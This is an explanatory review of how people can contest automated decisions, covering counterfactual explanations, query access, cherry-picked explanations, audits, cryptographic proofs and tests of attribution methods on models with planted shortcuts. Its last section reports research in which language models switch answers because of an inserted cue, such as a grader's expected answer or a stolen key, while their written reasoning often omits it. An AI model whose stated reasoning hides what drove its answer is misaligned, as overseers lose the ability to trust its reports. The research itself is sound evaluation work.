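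They support this with a theorem that ideal predictions based on more information produce no more wrong decisions on average. If wrong decisions are simply counted, this is guaranteed only when the cut-off is a probability of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and has 300 applicants who look alike, of whom 285 would repay. It approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. New evidence then shows that 200 of them are certain to repay and the other 100 each have an 85% chance. The lender now refuses those 100, 85 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 15 to 85.

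Weighting the mistakes can repair the theorem. A 90% cut-off makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a missed good loan. With that weighting, the lender's losses fall from 135 to 85. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims on average, but it can hurt applicants.

Overruling evidence is also hard to use. The lender has no model that includes the drafts, notes or other evidence an applicant brings, so the applicant has to explain why that evidence should change the estimate, and the two sides end up negotiating. Her case is strongest when the model predicts poorly in general or its prediction for her is very uncertain.

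### What a counterfactual exposes

Huang and Grote start with the ways decisions fail and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each failure.

Counterfactuals can help most in discrimination cases. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over hiring software that used personality tests. To claim that the test was the reason for his rejection, he needed the counterfactual that a better result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness caused the low result and that the illness did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another candidate with the same counterfactual might have no such reports. The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" needs less support, and may be enough by itself to justify overturning the decision.

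A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. From the counterfactual, he can learn which pattern the model relied on and explain why it does not apply to him. To do so, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own disease.

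For clerical errors, outdated records and faulty formulas, counterfactuals are inefficient, as with Aisha's debt ratio.

How useful explanations are depends on what the person contesting a decision has to prove. For contestation, Huang and Grote adopt the weaker of their two standards, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. Meeting it is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. Explanations therefore have a larger role than the theorems suggest. The German applicant cannot prove that the tree was wrong to refuse 1,344, but she has very good grounds for asking someone to look again. The applicant at 0.20 could also get a review, but the decision would stand.

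The weaker standard can be too weak. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models are wrong on some inputs, so if any nearby error justified a review, nearly everyone a model refused could demand one. A workable standard has to specify how close and how serious the error must be.

### Why advice for next time makes poor evidence

Recourse methods look for small changes that a person can make, so they leave out attributes that could show discrimination. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year is the smaller change, so a recourse method would report it and not tell Kenji that his race also made a difference. They argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change exists.

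Checking for forbidden factors one at a time is not enough either. A hiring model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her as a white man. Two attributes therefore require three checks. With k attributes that each have one alternative, the number of combinations is

2ᵏ − 1

which gives 31 for five attributes and 1,023 for ten. A decision-maker could run these automatically and report only the ones that change the result, but the applicant would have to trust it to do so. A decision-maker that selects the counterfactuals can leave out the damaging ones. Like partial dependence plots, these checks also miss proxies for attributes that the model never receives.

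### Queries that the affected person chooses

Since nobody can know in advance which counterfactual a person will need, Huang and Grote suggest letting her choose. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their "what-if" access, and Stewart offers the most detailed version.

Under Stewart's proposal, a person who gets an unfavourable decision has 30 days to request access. She can then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to a test copy of the system. For each, she sees the score, a confidence interval and her percentile rank, but not the model's internals. The organisation must run the same version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the presumption is in her favour.

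A change that should be irrelevant gives a person grounds for appeal if it moves their score across the cut-off or shifts their rank by more than 15 percentile points. For someone near the cut-off, 5 points is enough. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination are also grounds for appeal. The organisation must then justify the difference, and an independent adjudicator decides. Stewart treats these numbers as adjustable and estimates that a 10-point threshold would flag about 40% of changes, compared with about 8% for a 20-point threshold.

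In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises it to 0.71. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it to 0.58. These results are good reasons to question the employer, but the new name changes both the apparent sex and the apparent ethnicity, so Maria would need more queries to separate their effects. Replacing older programming technologies on her CV with newer ones also raises her score, to 0.69, and an employer might have a legitimate reason to care about that. Stewart leaves such disputes to the adjudicator.

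Stewart's standard tests for credit decisions cover changes of presentation, such as the format of an address or whether the applicant gives her pay by the hour or by the year. Ana would learn from them that abbreviating "Street" makes no difference to her score, which doesn't help her. She has to come up with her own test, entering her new address, and when she does, her score crosses the cut-off.

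The query alone is not enough to overturn the decision. A former neighbour who still lives in the listed district could enter Ana's new address and also gain 15 points. That would show that the lender counts the district, and the neighbour could ask the lender to explain why. Unlike the neighbour, Ana can prove with an electricity bill that the new address is hers. If the test page opened with her stored details filled in, she would probably notice the old address before running any query.

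### Objections to giving people queries

The most obvious objection is that queries expose trade secrets. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a system with many inputs. This is plausible for a complicated model, but not for a simple one that returns exact scores. Four queries were enough to reconstruct the rule Ana's lender used, and 50 are enough to work out every weight in a points-based rule with 49 inputs. Returning only the decision or a rounded score would make reconstruction harder, but it would also hide smaller effects from honest applicants.

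Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access may reveal proprietary information, and that training many models and reading extra evidence may be expensive. They reply that a right to contest means little without access, and that an organisation that can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

People might also use queries to game the system. An applicant who learns that a certain job title raises her score may use it whether or not it describes her work. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so gaming could deepen inequality. According to Stewart, fair housing testers in the United States have since 1968 submitted paired applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, without the gaming that people predicted. The comparison is imperfect because those testers look for discrimination and have no application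 of their own to improve. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would let only licensed representatives or other intermediaries run the tests.

Limits meant to prevent gaming can also hinder honest use. One of Stewart's appendices proposes a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications. As written, this would prevent someone with a 30-day window from using most of her 50 queries.

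An organisation could also cheat by making its test copy pass the standard tests while the live system kept discriminating, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual inputs, logs that record whether the test copy works differently from the live system, and penalties. The affected person could not detect this cheating from her own queries, so she would depend on someone with internal access.

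Privacy is another reason to cap the number of queries. Huang and Grote note that methods for protecting sensitive information work only with such a cap, and they would set it according to what is at stake in the decision.

The most serious difficulty may be that queries require skill. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. An applicant with 50 queries who doesn't suspect which input matters could use them all on the wrong ones. Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the law, the field and the system, and who can suggest what to test. Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services, reports in plain language and standard tests that run on request, but concedes that trained testers, not people looking for a home, carry out fair housing tests. This much help would mean the proposal is no longer cheap, although showing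 everyone their stored record would still require little skill.

### Whether there is a right to an explanation

These burdens matter to a dispute among philosophers about whether people have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they do, because they need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put their interests to decision-makers and to plan their conduct around the rules. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. She argues that opacity seriously threatens it, and that explaining the rules and their justification protects it without imposing too great a burden.

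Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, replies that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and that it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes. Taylor argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, which makes no more sense for an algorithm than blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. This is a good argument against asking a model for its reasons. It has less force when the applicant asks the bank, which chose the model and the cut-off and can answer for both, and it doesn't apply to Ana's request to see her record, which is not a request for reasons.

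Grote and Paulo (2025) object that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations correctly. Huang and Grote report that the pair would prefer independent institutions to establish that systems are safe, as happens with medicines. In this later paper, Grote and his new co-author are more sympathetic to the individual and object that such proposals remove people's agency. Even if an institution correctly certified that a lender's system is right 95% of the time, an applicant in the other 5% would still need a way to show that the decision about her was wrong.

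Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Critics also object that such a right would set a double standard, since institutions rarely have to explain human decisions in such detail. Stewart answers that a lawyer can question a human official under oath but cannot cross-examine an algorithm. However, an algorithm can decide the same case again with only one fact changed, which no official can do reliably. This supports a right to test a decision more than a right to have it explained.

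Some explanations may leave people with less control. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that someone who receives a counterfactual has to take it on authority because she cannot examine the reasons behind it. If a child protection agency told parents what to change to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, however intrusive the advice. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, by standards that citizens settle politically. This could help people who object to a policy, but Ana would not learn from it that her address was out of date.

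Buijsman defends explanations partly on the critics' own terms. People who can challenge mistakes help to correct them, which improves outcomes over time. Some challenges need more than accurate data, because a person may accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning. Ana's former neighbours are in this position, and before they can argue with the lender, they have to find out that they lose 15 points for living in their district, and why.

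## Tests of how freely an explanation can be chosen

The lender largely controls whether Ana's former neighbours find out about the 15 points, because it could truthfully tell them only about their income or debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that explanations that highlight a few inputs and hide the rest of the model give decision-makers "unchecked power".

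How a decision-maker uses this power depends on its interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use the system to understand it, so the company will look for the most helpful explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one she cannot contest. Most applicants get only one explanation, which rules out the repeated dealings that might otherwise keep the bank honest.

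Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

### How far explanations of one decision diverge

Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone has a high income, using Adult, a standard set of US census records. They explained its prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, with LIME, and with attributions derived from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to the first of the 12 inputs, whereas DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth. The methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Bordt and colleagues see this as the problem, because the decision-maker chooses what to measure.

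Even when the method is fixed, its settings can still be chosen, such as the reference group whose average score SHAP starts from. Bordt and colleagues used a simulated dataset with two groups of people. When they changed the reference group from one of these groups to everyone, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to another. Section 1 compared Ana with all applicants, but her lender could compare her only with applicants from listed districts, whose average score is 50 if their incomes and debts are typical.

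| Input | Ana compared with all applicants | Ana compared with applicants from listed districts |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −5 |
| Debt | −2 | −2 |
| Listed district | −12 | 0 |
| Total | −19 | −7 |

Both columns are correct, and the lender could defend the second as a comparison with her neighbours. But Ana would probably conclude from it that her address made no difference.

Counterfactuals leave even more room for choice. Using a common type of black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for gradient-boosted trees also worked for logistic regression, although both models had made the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from those of the same model trained on random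 labels, so an explanation can look sensible when the model has learned nothing. Many of these comparisons concern a single case, so they show that explanations can diverge but not how often.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying results for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) compares its own method, COACH, with an older one, NICE. On a set of home-equity credit records, COACH changed 58% of the inputs and NICE only 14%, but COACH's suggestions were 22% closer to real applicants whom the model accepted. Choosing between them depends on whether advice with fewer changes or more realistic advice matters more, and there is no neutral way to decide that.

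Attributions can be steadier than counterfactuals. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of replacing exact numbers with bands, such as age groups. With three bands of equal width, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically moved, which was enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking, but the top three never changed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares 27 models that predict wine quality about equally well. LIME gave the same top input for all of them in every test case, while SHAP's top input differed between models in roughly 10 to 12% of comparisons. A lender that must report the top three inputs under one fixed method therefore probably has much less freedom than one that may report any valid counterfactual. However, a lender that searches for a favourable explanation may find more variation than these tests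 did.

### A ranking chosen after the fact

A decision-maker can have good reasons not to report the smallest change, since, as Wachter and colleagues themselves noted, it may not be the most helpful one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines cherry-picking relative to a procedure, which consists of the model, the methods that generate counterfactuals and a ranking, such as "fewest changes first". This procedure gives a ranked list of candidates for each person, and a decision-maker cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the top one.

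In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of five sets of changes would have got her the loan:

| Option | Income (€) | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | 30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
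| 4 | 35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | 30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The distance is a straight-line distance. It counts a change of gender or job as 1, and scales income and age so that the largest change in the table also counts as 1.

If the lender ranks by the number of changes, it has to report option 1, which mentions gender. But it can look at the candidates before announcing that it ranks by distance. Option 3 then ranks first by 0.019, and the woman learns only about her income, job and age. Distance is a standard criterion, and an honest lender might also have reported option 3, so an auditor who sees the announced ranking finds nothing wrong with it.

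Option 1 does not prove discrimination, because the extra €3,000 might have been enough without the change of gender. A single query would settle this. If the model still refuses the woman with an income of €28,000, gender made the difference. Huang and Grote's proposal on forbidden factors would also make switching the ranking pointless, because the woman could rely on option 1 wherever it ranked. However, the lender would still be the one searching for such counterfactuals.

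### What an auditor of the procedure can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect this kind of selection on the Adult data. They used a version of DiCE that swaps a person's inputs for other people's values, one input at first and then more, until the prediction changes. Its results depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices, so they used ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations per person. The explanation provider secretly avoided candidates that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

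An auditor with full access has the code, model, seeds and ranking that the provider has declared, and can rerun everything. Ten cases were enough to detect the provider's selection when it claimed to report the nearest candidate. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no sign of selection, and only 8 of the first 100 revealed it. Candidates often tie on the number of changes, so the provider can choose among them without breaking its own rule.

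An auditor with this much access can check more cases. If 8% of cases reveal the selection, she has a 43% chance of missing it when she checks ten random cases, but only a 5% chance when she checks 36. The more serious problem is that she can check only the declared procedure, so a provider that tries several procedures and declares the one that suits it will pass every rerun.

An auditor with partial access may lack the seeds or the model. To see how much the seeds matter, Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the counterfactual seed 50 times, each with and without the restriction on sensitive inputs. All 100 pairs of runs used the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one, so the cherry-picked explanations were better by this measure. DiCE stops at the first change that works, and blocking some inputs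 can keep it from making pointless changes. An auditor who sees one run therefore can't treat a good score as evidence that the explanations weren't cherry-picked. Many runs would show the restriction's effect more clearly, but the auditor would need enough access to do them.

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor can't detect cherry-picking if she has only the explanations and nothing limits which models and methods the provider might have used, because any explanation could have come from some model and some method.

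### Pooling many people's explanations

Refused applicants, or journalists working with them, could collect explanations and look for contradictions. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model of income and gender. If the lender tells one applicant to earn more and another to earn less, with gender unchanged both times, at least one explanation did not come from that model, because in a linear model extra income either always helps or always hurts. Hinns and colleagues show that such contradictions can expose a false report when the declared type of model is simple, but a flexible model could produce both pieces of advice.

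*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the decision-maker to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away and blames his white shoes. The man can't refute this from his own case, but if another guest gets in wearing white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. The equivalent for a lender is two applicants who match on every input the lender admits to using but get different decisions.

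To estimate how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data. They then replaced real applicants' values for employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner with other applicants' values. Replacing all four changed 4.25% of decisions, and replacing only sex and status changed 0.27%. They calculate that an outsider would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that the model ignores these inputs. If each pair is an independent draw, those rates imply fewer pairs, about 107 and 1,700.

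These applicants were artificial, and real ones who match on the other 20 inputs would be rare, so in practice this test requires query access. It also relies on decisions rather than the content of explanations. This supports the advice of Bordt and colleagues that an examiner who can query the model should test it directly and ignore the decision-maker's explanations. They go too far in calling explanations useless to such an examiner, since Yadav and colleagues proved in *XAudit* that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries. But that result requires correct explanations, and *XAudit* leaves auditing with incorrect ones to future research.

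An auditor can also pool explanations from many people to test whether they fit the model's decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region where it should hold. The auditor gets a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and counts how often each rule fails to match the decisions inside its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the sample she needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

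Suppose an anchor covers 5% of applicants and the lender claims to refuse nearly all of them. A pool of 1,000 people would include about 50 of these applicants, and 15 approvals among them would refute the claim. If the anchor covered one applicant in a million, the pool would probably include no other applicant to check the claim against.

Regions can be extremely small when there are many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with d inputs where, for some people, any linear explanation either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most

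3¹⁻ᵈ

of the population. With 20 inputs, this is less than one person in a billion. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the general result with later theory that applies to anchors. The dataset is artificial, though, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few inputs. Their result does not cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

Explanations can pass this check and still mislead. If Ana's lender cited income in every explanation and never mentioned districts, each explanation could still be accurate. To establish trust, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want an independent auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

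### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because selection is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues propose reducing the number of choices beforehand. A lender would declare its method, ranking, random seeds and computing budget. The budget would be measured in steps, since a faster computer can search more in the same time. Rules would determine the seeds or require results from several seeds. Regulators would choose a common procedure for each field, such as banking. To prevent the change of ranking in the example, the lender would have to declare its ranking before seeing any candidates.

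A prescribed method will be partly arbitrary, as the comparison of COACH and NICE shows. This seems acceptable, because even an arbitrary rule stops a lender from choosing a method case by case. But the rule has to be detailed. If a regulator prescribed SHAP without specifying the reference group, Ana's lender could choose one that removed her district from the explanation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, with guaranteed bounds, so lenders could no longer blame differences on estimation error. It still leaves the reference group to be chosen, and it mentions vulnerability to manipulation. The lender also still chooses the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that one accurate model is inappropriate and another is not.

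*Leaf Values as Coordinates* offers a simpler check. Its explanations are tables whose rows add up to the gap between the person's result and the recommended one. In 2,060 tests on five datasets, a checker that had only the table recovered the gap almost exactly. A reviewer could therefore verify the arithmetic without seeing the model, but the rows would add up just as well if the lender had taken the table from a different model.

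### Proving that an explanation came from the model

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to rule out such a swap. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. When an applicant submits her inputs, the lender returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her verify that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model and reveals nothing more about the weights.

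LIME generates made-up applicants at random, so a lender could rerun it until it gave an explanation the lender liked. To prevent this, the lender commits to a secret random number in advance, and the applicant sends another with her query. The sum of the two determines the made-up applicants, so neither side can steer the outcome. The proof covers those applicants, the model's decisions about them and the linear equation fitted to the results.

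Yadav and colleagues measured the overhead for small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, using three datasets, two of them credit records. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby point where the model's decision changes, then explains the model there.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
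| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

A lender could prove 1,000 LIME explanations one after another in about 20 hours on a single large server, at 1.17 minutes each. The applicant can check each proof in almost no time. But these networks are tiny, and proofs for a larger model would take longer. Rounding the weights to suit the cryptography also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

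An authentic explanation can still be uninformative. If an applicant is far below the cut-off, the model may refuse every made-up applicant similar to her, so LIME has no difference to explain. The lender could still prove that it computed this explanation correctly. BorderLIME reduces the problem but takes about four times as much computation. Proving that an explanation is authentic also doesn't change what a LIME coefficient can establish about whether a refusal was right.

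The committed model may itself be the problem. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which people built models whose explanations conceal a factor the model uses, and *ExpProof* would certify those explanations too. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees. It lets a lender prove that its committed model was trained with the stated algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. This would expose a lender that departed from the stated algorithm, but not one whose repayment records were biased.

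The certified decision may be more useful to Ana than the certified explanation. To check a proof of her refusal, she would need the inputs behind it, including her old address. She could then submit her current address and get proof that the same committed model approves her. The lender could not claim that it had updated the model or that she had tested a different copy.

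## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

A cryptographic proof can show that an explanation came from the lender's model, but not whether the explanation would reveal a flaw in that model. This is hard to check with a real lender, because outsiders don't know what flaws to expect. Researchers therefore train a model with a flaw they have chosen, or pick one whose behaviour they can measure independently, and see which kinds of evidence reveal that flaw or behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, attributions are no better than guessing, and these tests show how well they do on particular trained models.

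### Planted flaws in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on an irrelevant tag that a hospital adds to its images. An ordinary accuracy test probably wouldn't reveal this. Test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so the model still does well on them (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

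To test whether explanations help people detect shortcuts a network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues trained neural networks on images they had altered. Some networks learned to sort hand X-rays by stage of development from a set in which every pre-puberty image had a hospital tag pasted onto it. For other networks, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to images from other age groups and counted how often the prediction changed to "pre-puberty". They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three alterations.

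They then produced attribution maps, which score each pixel by its share in the output. All four methods they tried are based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. The table shows how similar pairs of maps were for the hand X-rays with the tag. Unrelated images score close to 0, and Adebayo and colleagues treat scores above 0.75 as highly similar.

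| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed model and normal model on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspected the tag could use these maps to confirm that the flawed model relies on it. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so she would have rejected a sound model too. If she looked only at untagged images, Guided Backprop would have given her much the same map for both models. The other methods' maps differed more between the two models, but she would have no normal model to compare with, and an untagged image has no tag to highlight. None of the methods reliably revealed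 the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the examiner names. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only if the examiner named them. A third approach, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, worked only if the examiner started from an image that contained the signal.

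Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. When nobody had warned them about possible flaws, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people hesitate but not reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew what to look for and used TCAV.

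These results cover only images and a few methods, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the examiner does not know the flaw in advance. Still, the engineer is in a similar position to Ana. An attribution for "listed district" helps someone who already suspects her address, but without that suspicion she has to notice it among everything else.

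### Whether the map depends on the model at all

In a well-known success for attribution maps, researchers noticed in 2019 that a map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared mostly on pictures of horses, and they concluded that the map had revealed what the model had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

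Each network trained on one of three versions of the pictures. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, so it was useless. The last had no watermarks. Accuracy was measured with AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Networks trained with the useful watermark scored 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had come to rely on it. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 in both cases.

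The watermark stood out hardly any more in the attribution maps of networks that relied on it than in those of the other networks, though it should have stood out much more if such maps show what a model has learned. For all three kinds of network, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was there, and about the average when it wasn't. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been useful or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks, and a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, produced similar maps.

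Clark and colleagues also reversed how the computer stores colours, so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. This does not change the picture, and retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with two of the five methods, including a version of SHAP, the watermark now lowered the importance that they assigned to its area instead of raising it.

They conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous things are in the picture. This undermines the horse example, since the map might have highlighted the watermark whether or not the model used it. The study is limited, though, because it used the methods' default settings and ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative. Its findings may also not apply to loan files, which have nothing quite like a bright watermark.

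A flaw can also involve something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training pictures. When the model misclassified a sheep, a standard attribution map highlighted the sheep, because the picture contained no patch to highlight. The cause became visible only through the training images. Tables are easier in this respect because an empty entry still has a column, so SHAP can give it an attribution.

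*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a way to find unknown shortcuts in a vision model. The method breaks the model's internal activations into concepts and calculates how each would change if the model took one training step to correct its mistakes. Shortcut concepts tend to become more active when the step corrects a missed case and less active when it corrects a false alarm, while concepts that belong to the class change more evenly. An auditor would need access to the model's internals and to cases with known answers, but would not have to guess the flaw first.

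### Attributions for text and tables

Loan and benefit models mostly use data in tables, where attributions have done better, though unevenly. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* tests whether attributions rank the inputs in order of their real effect on the model. On a scale where random attributions score 0 and a perfect match scores 1, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices. For models of wine quality, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. The wine data contain eleven chemical measurements that tend to vary together, which makes their effects harder to separate. The entries in a credit file often overlap in the same way. LIME named the same top input for every wine model, so an explanation can be very stable and still rank the inputs poorly.

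An explanation is easy to overestimate when the correct one is unknown. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that attribution methods for text favour certain words and positions regardless of the model's task, and that two common measures of faithfulness failed to identify the method with the strongest bias. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing the correct explanations in advance, and reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods.

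Accurate attributions can also fail to show whether an input changed a decision. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tests whether protected characteristics changed a decision by querying the model twice, first with the person's real record and then with sex, race and age group set to the values of the advantaged group and everything else unchanged. If the decision changes, those inputs made the difference. On the Adult income data, Barach also tried to identify the affected decisions from the protected inputs' share of the total attribution. The AUROC was 0.265, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

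The lender's rule shows how this can happen. Both applicants in the table live in a listed district, and the lender refuses both because they score below 55.

| | Income | Debt | Score | Score outside a listed district | District's share of the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 50 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 44% |
| Applicant B | 100 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 18% |

The district has a larger share in A's explanation than in B's, but only B was refused the loan because of it. The lender would have refused A anyway. Attribution shares do not take into account how far each applicant is from the cut-off.

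Ranking decisions by how much the score changed between the two queries identified the affected ones with an AUROC of 0.963. That figure is partly circular, because Barach defines an affected decision by the same pair of queries. The ranking may still be useful in practice, since reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the candidates who had lost out, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership. The test would still miss proxies that the auditor doesn't think to replace.

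### Cues that change a language model's answer

A language model can write a reason for any decision, and many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers can't read the true reason directly and compare it with the stated one, so they add a possible reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

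Anthropic published a version of this test in 2025 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeats the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Using 498 questions and six kinds of cue, Young found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer.

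The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 70% of these cases overall, but this ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of cue also made a large difference:

| Cue | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor prefers this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
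| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth cue moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. Young excluded it from this comparison because it rarely changed the model's answer and added no text that could be mentioned in the reasoning.

Cues that suggest cheating appeared in the models' reasoning more often than cues that apply social pressure. Explanations of decisions about people may therefore leave out influences such as an employer's stated preference or an earlier officer's opinion, which are closer to social pressure than to a stolen answer key.

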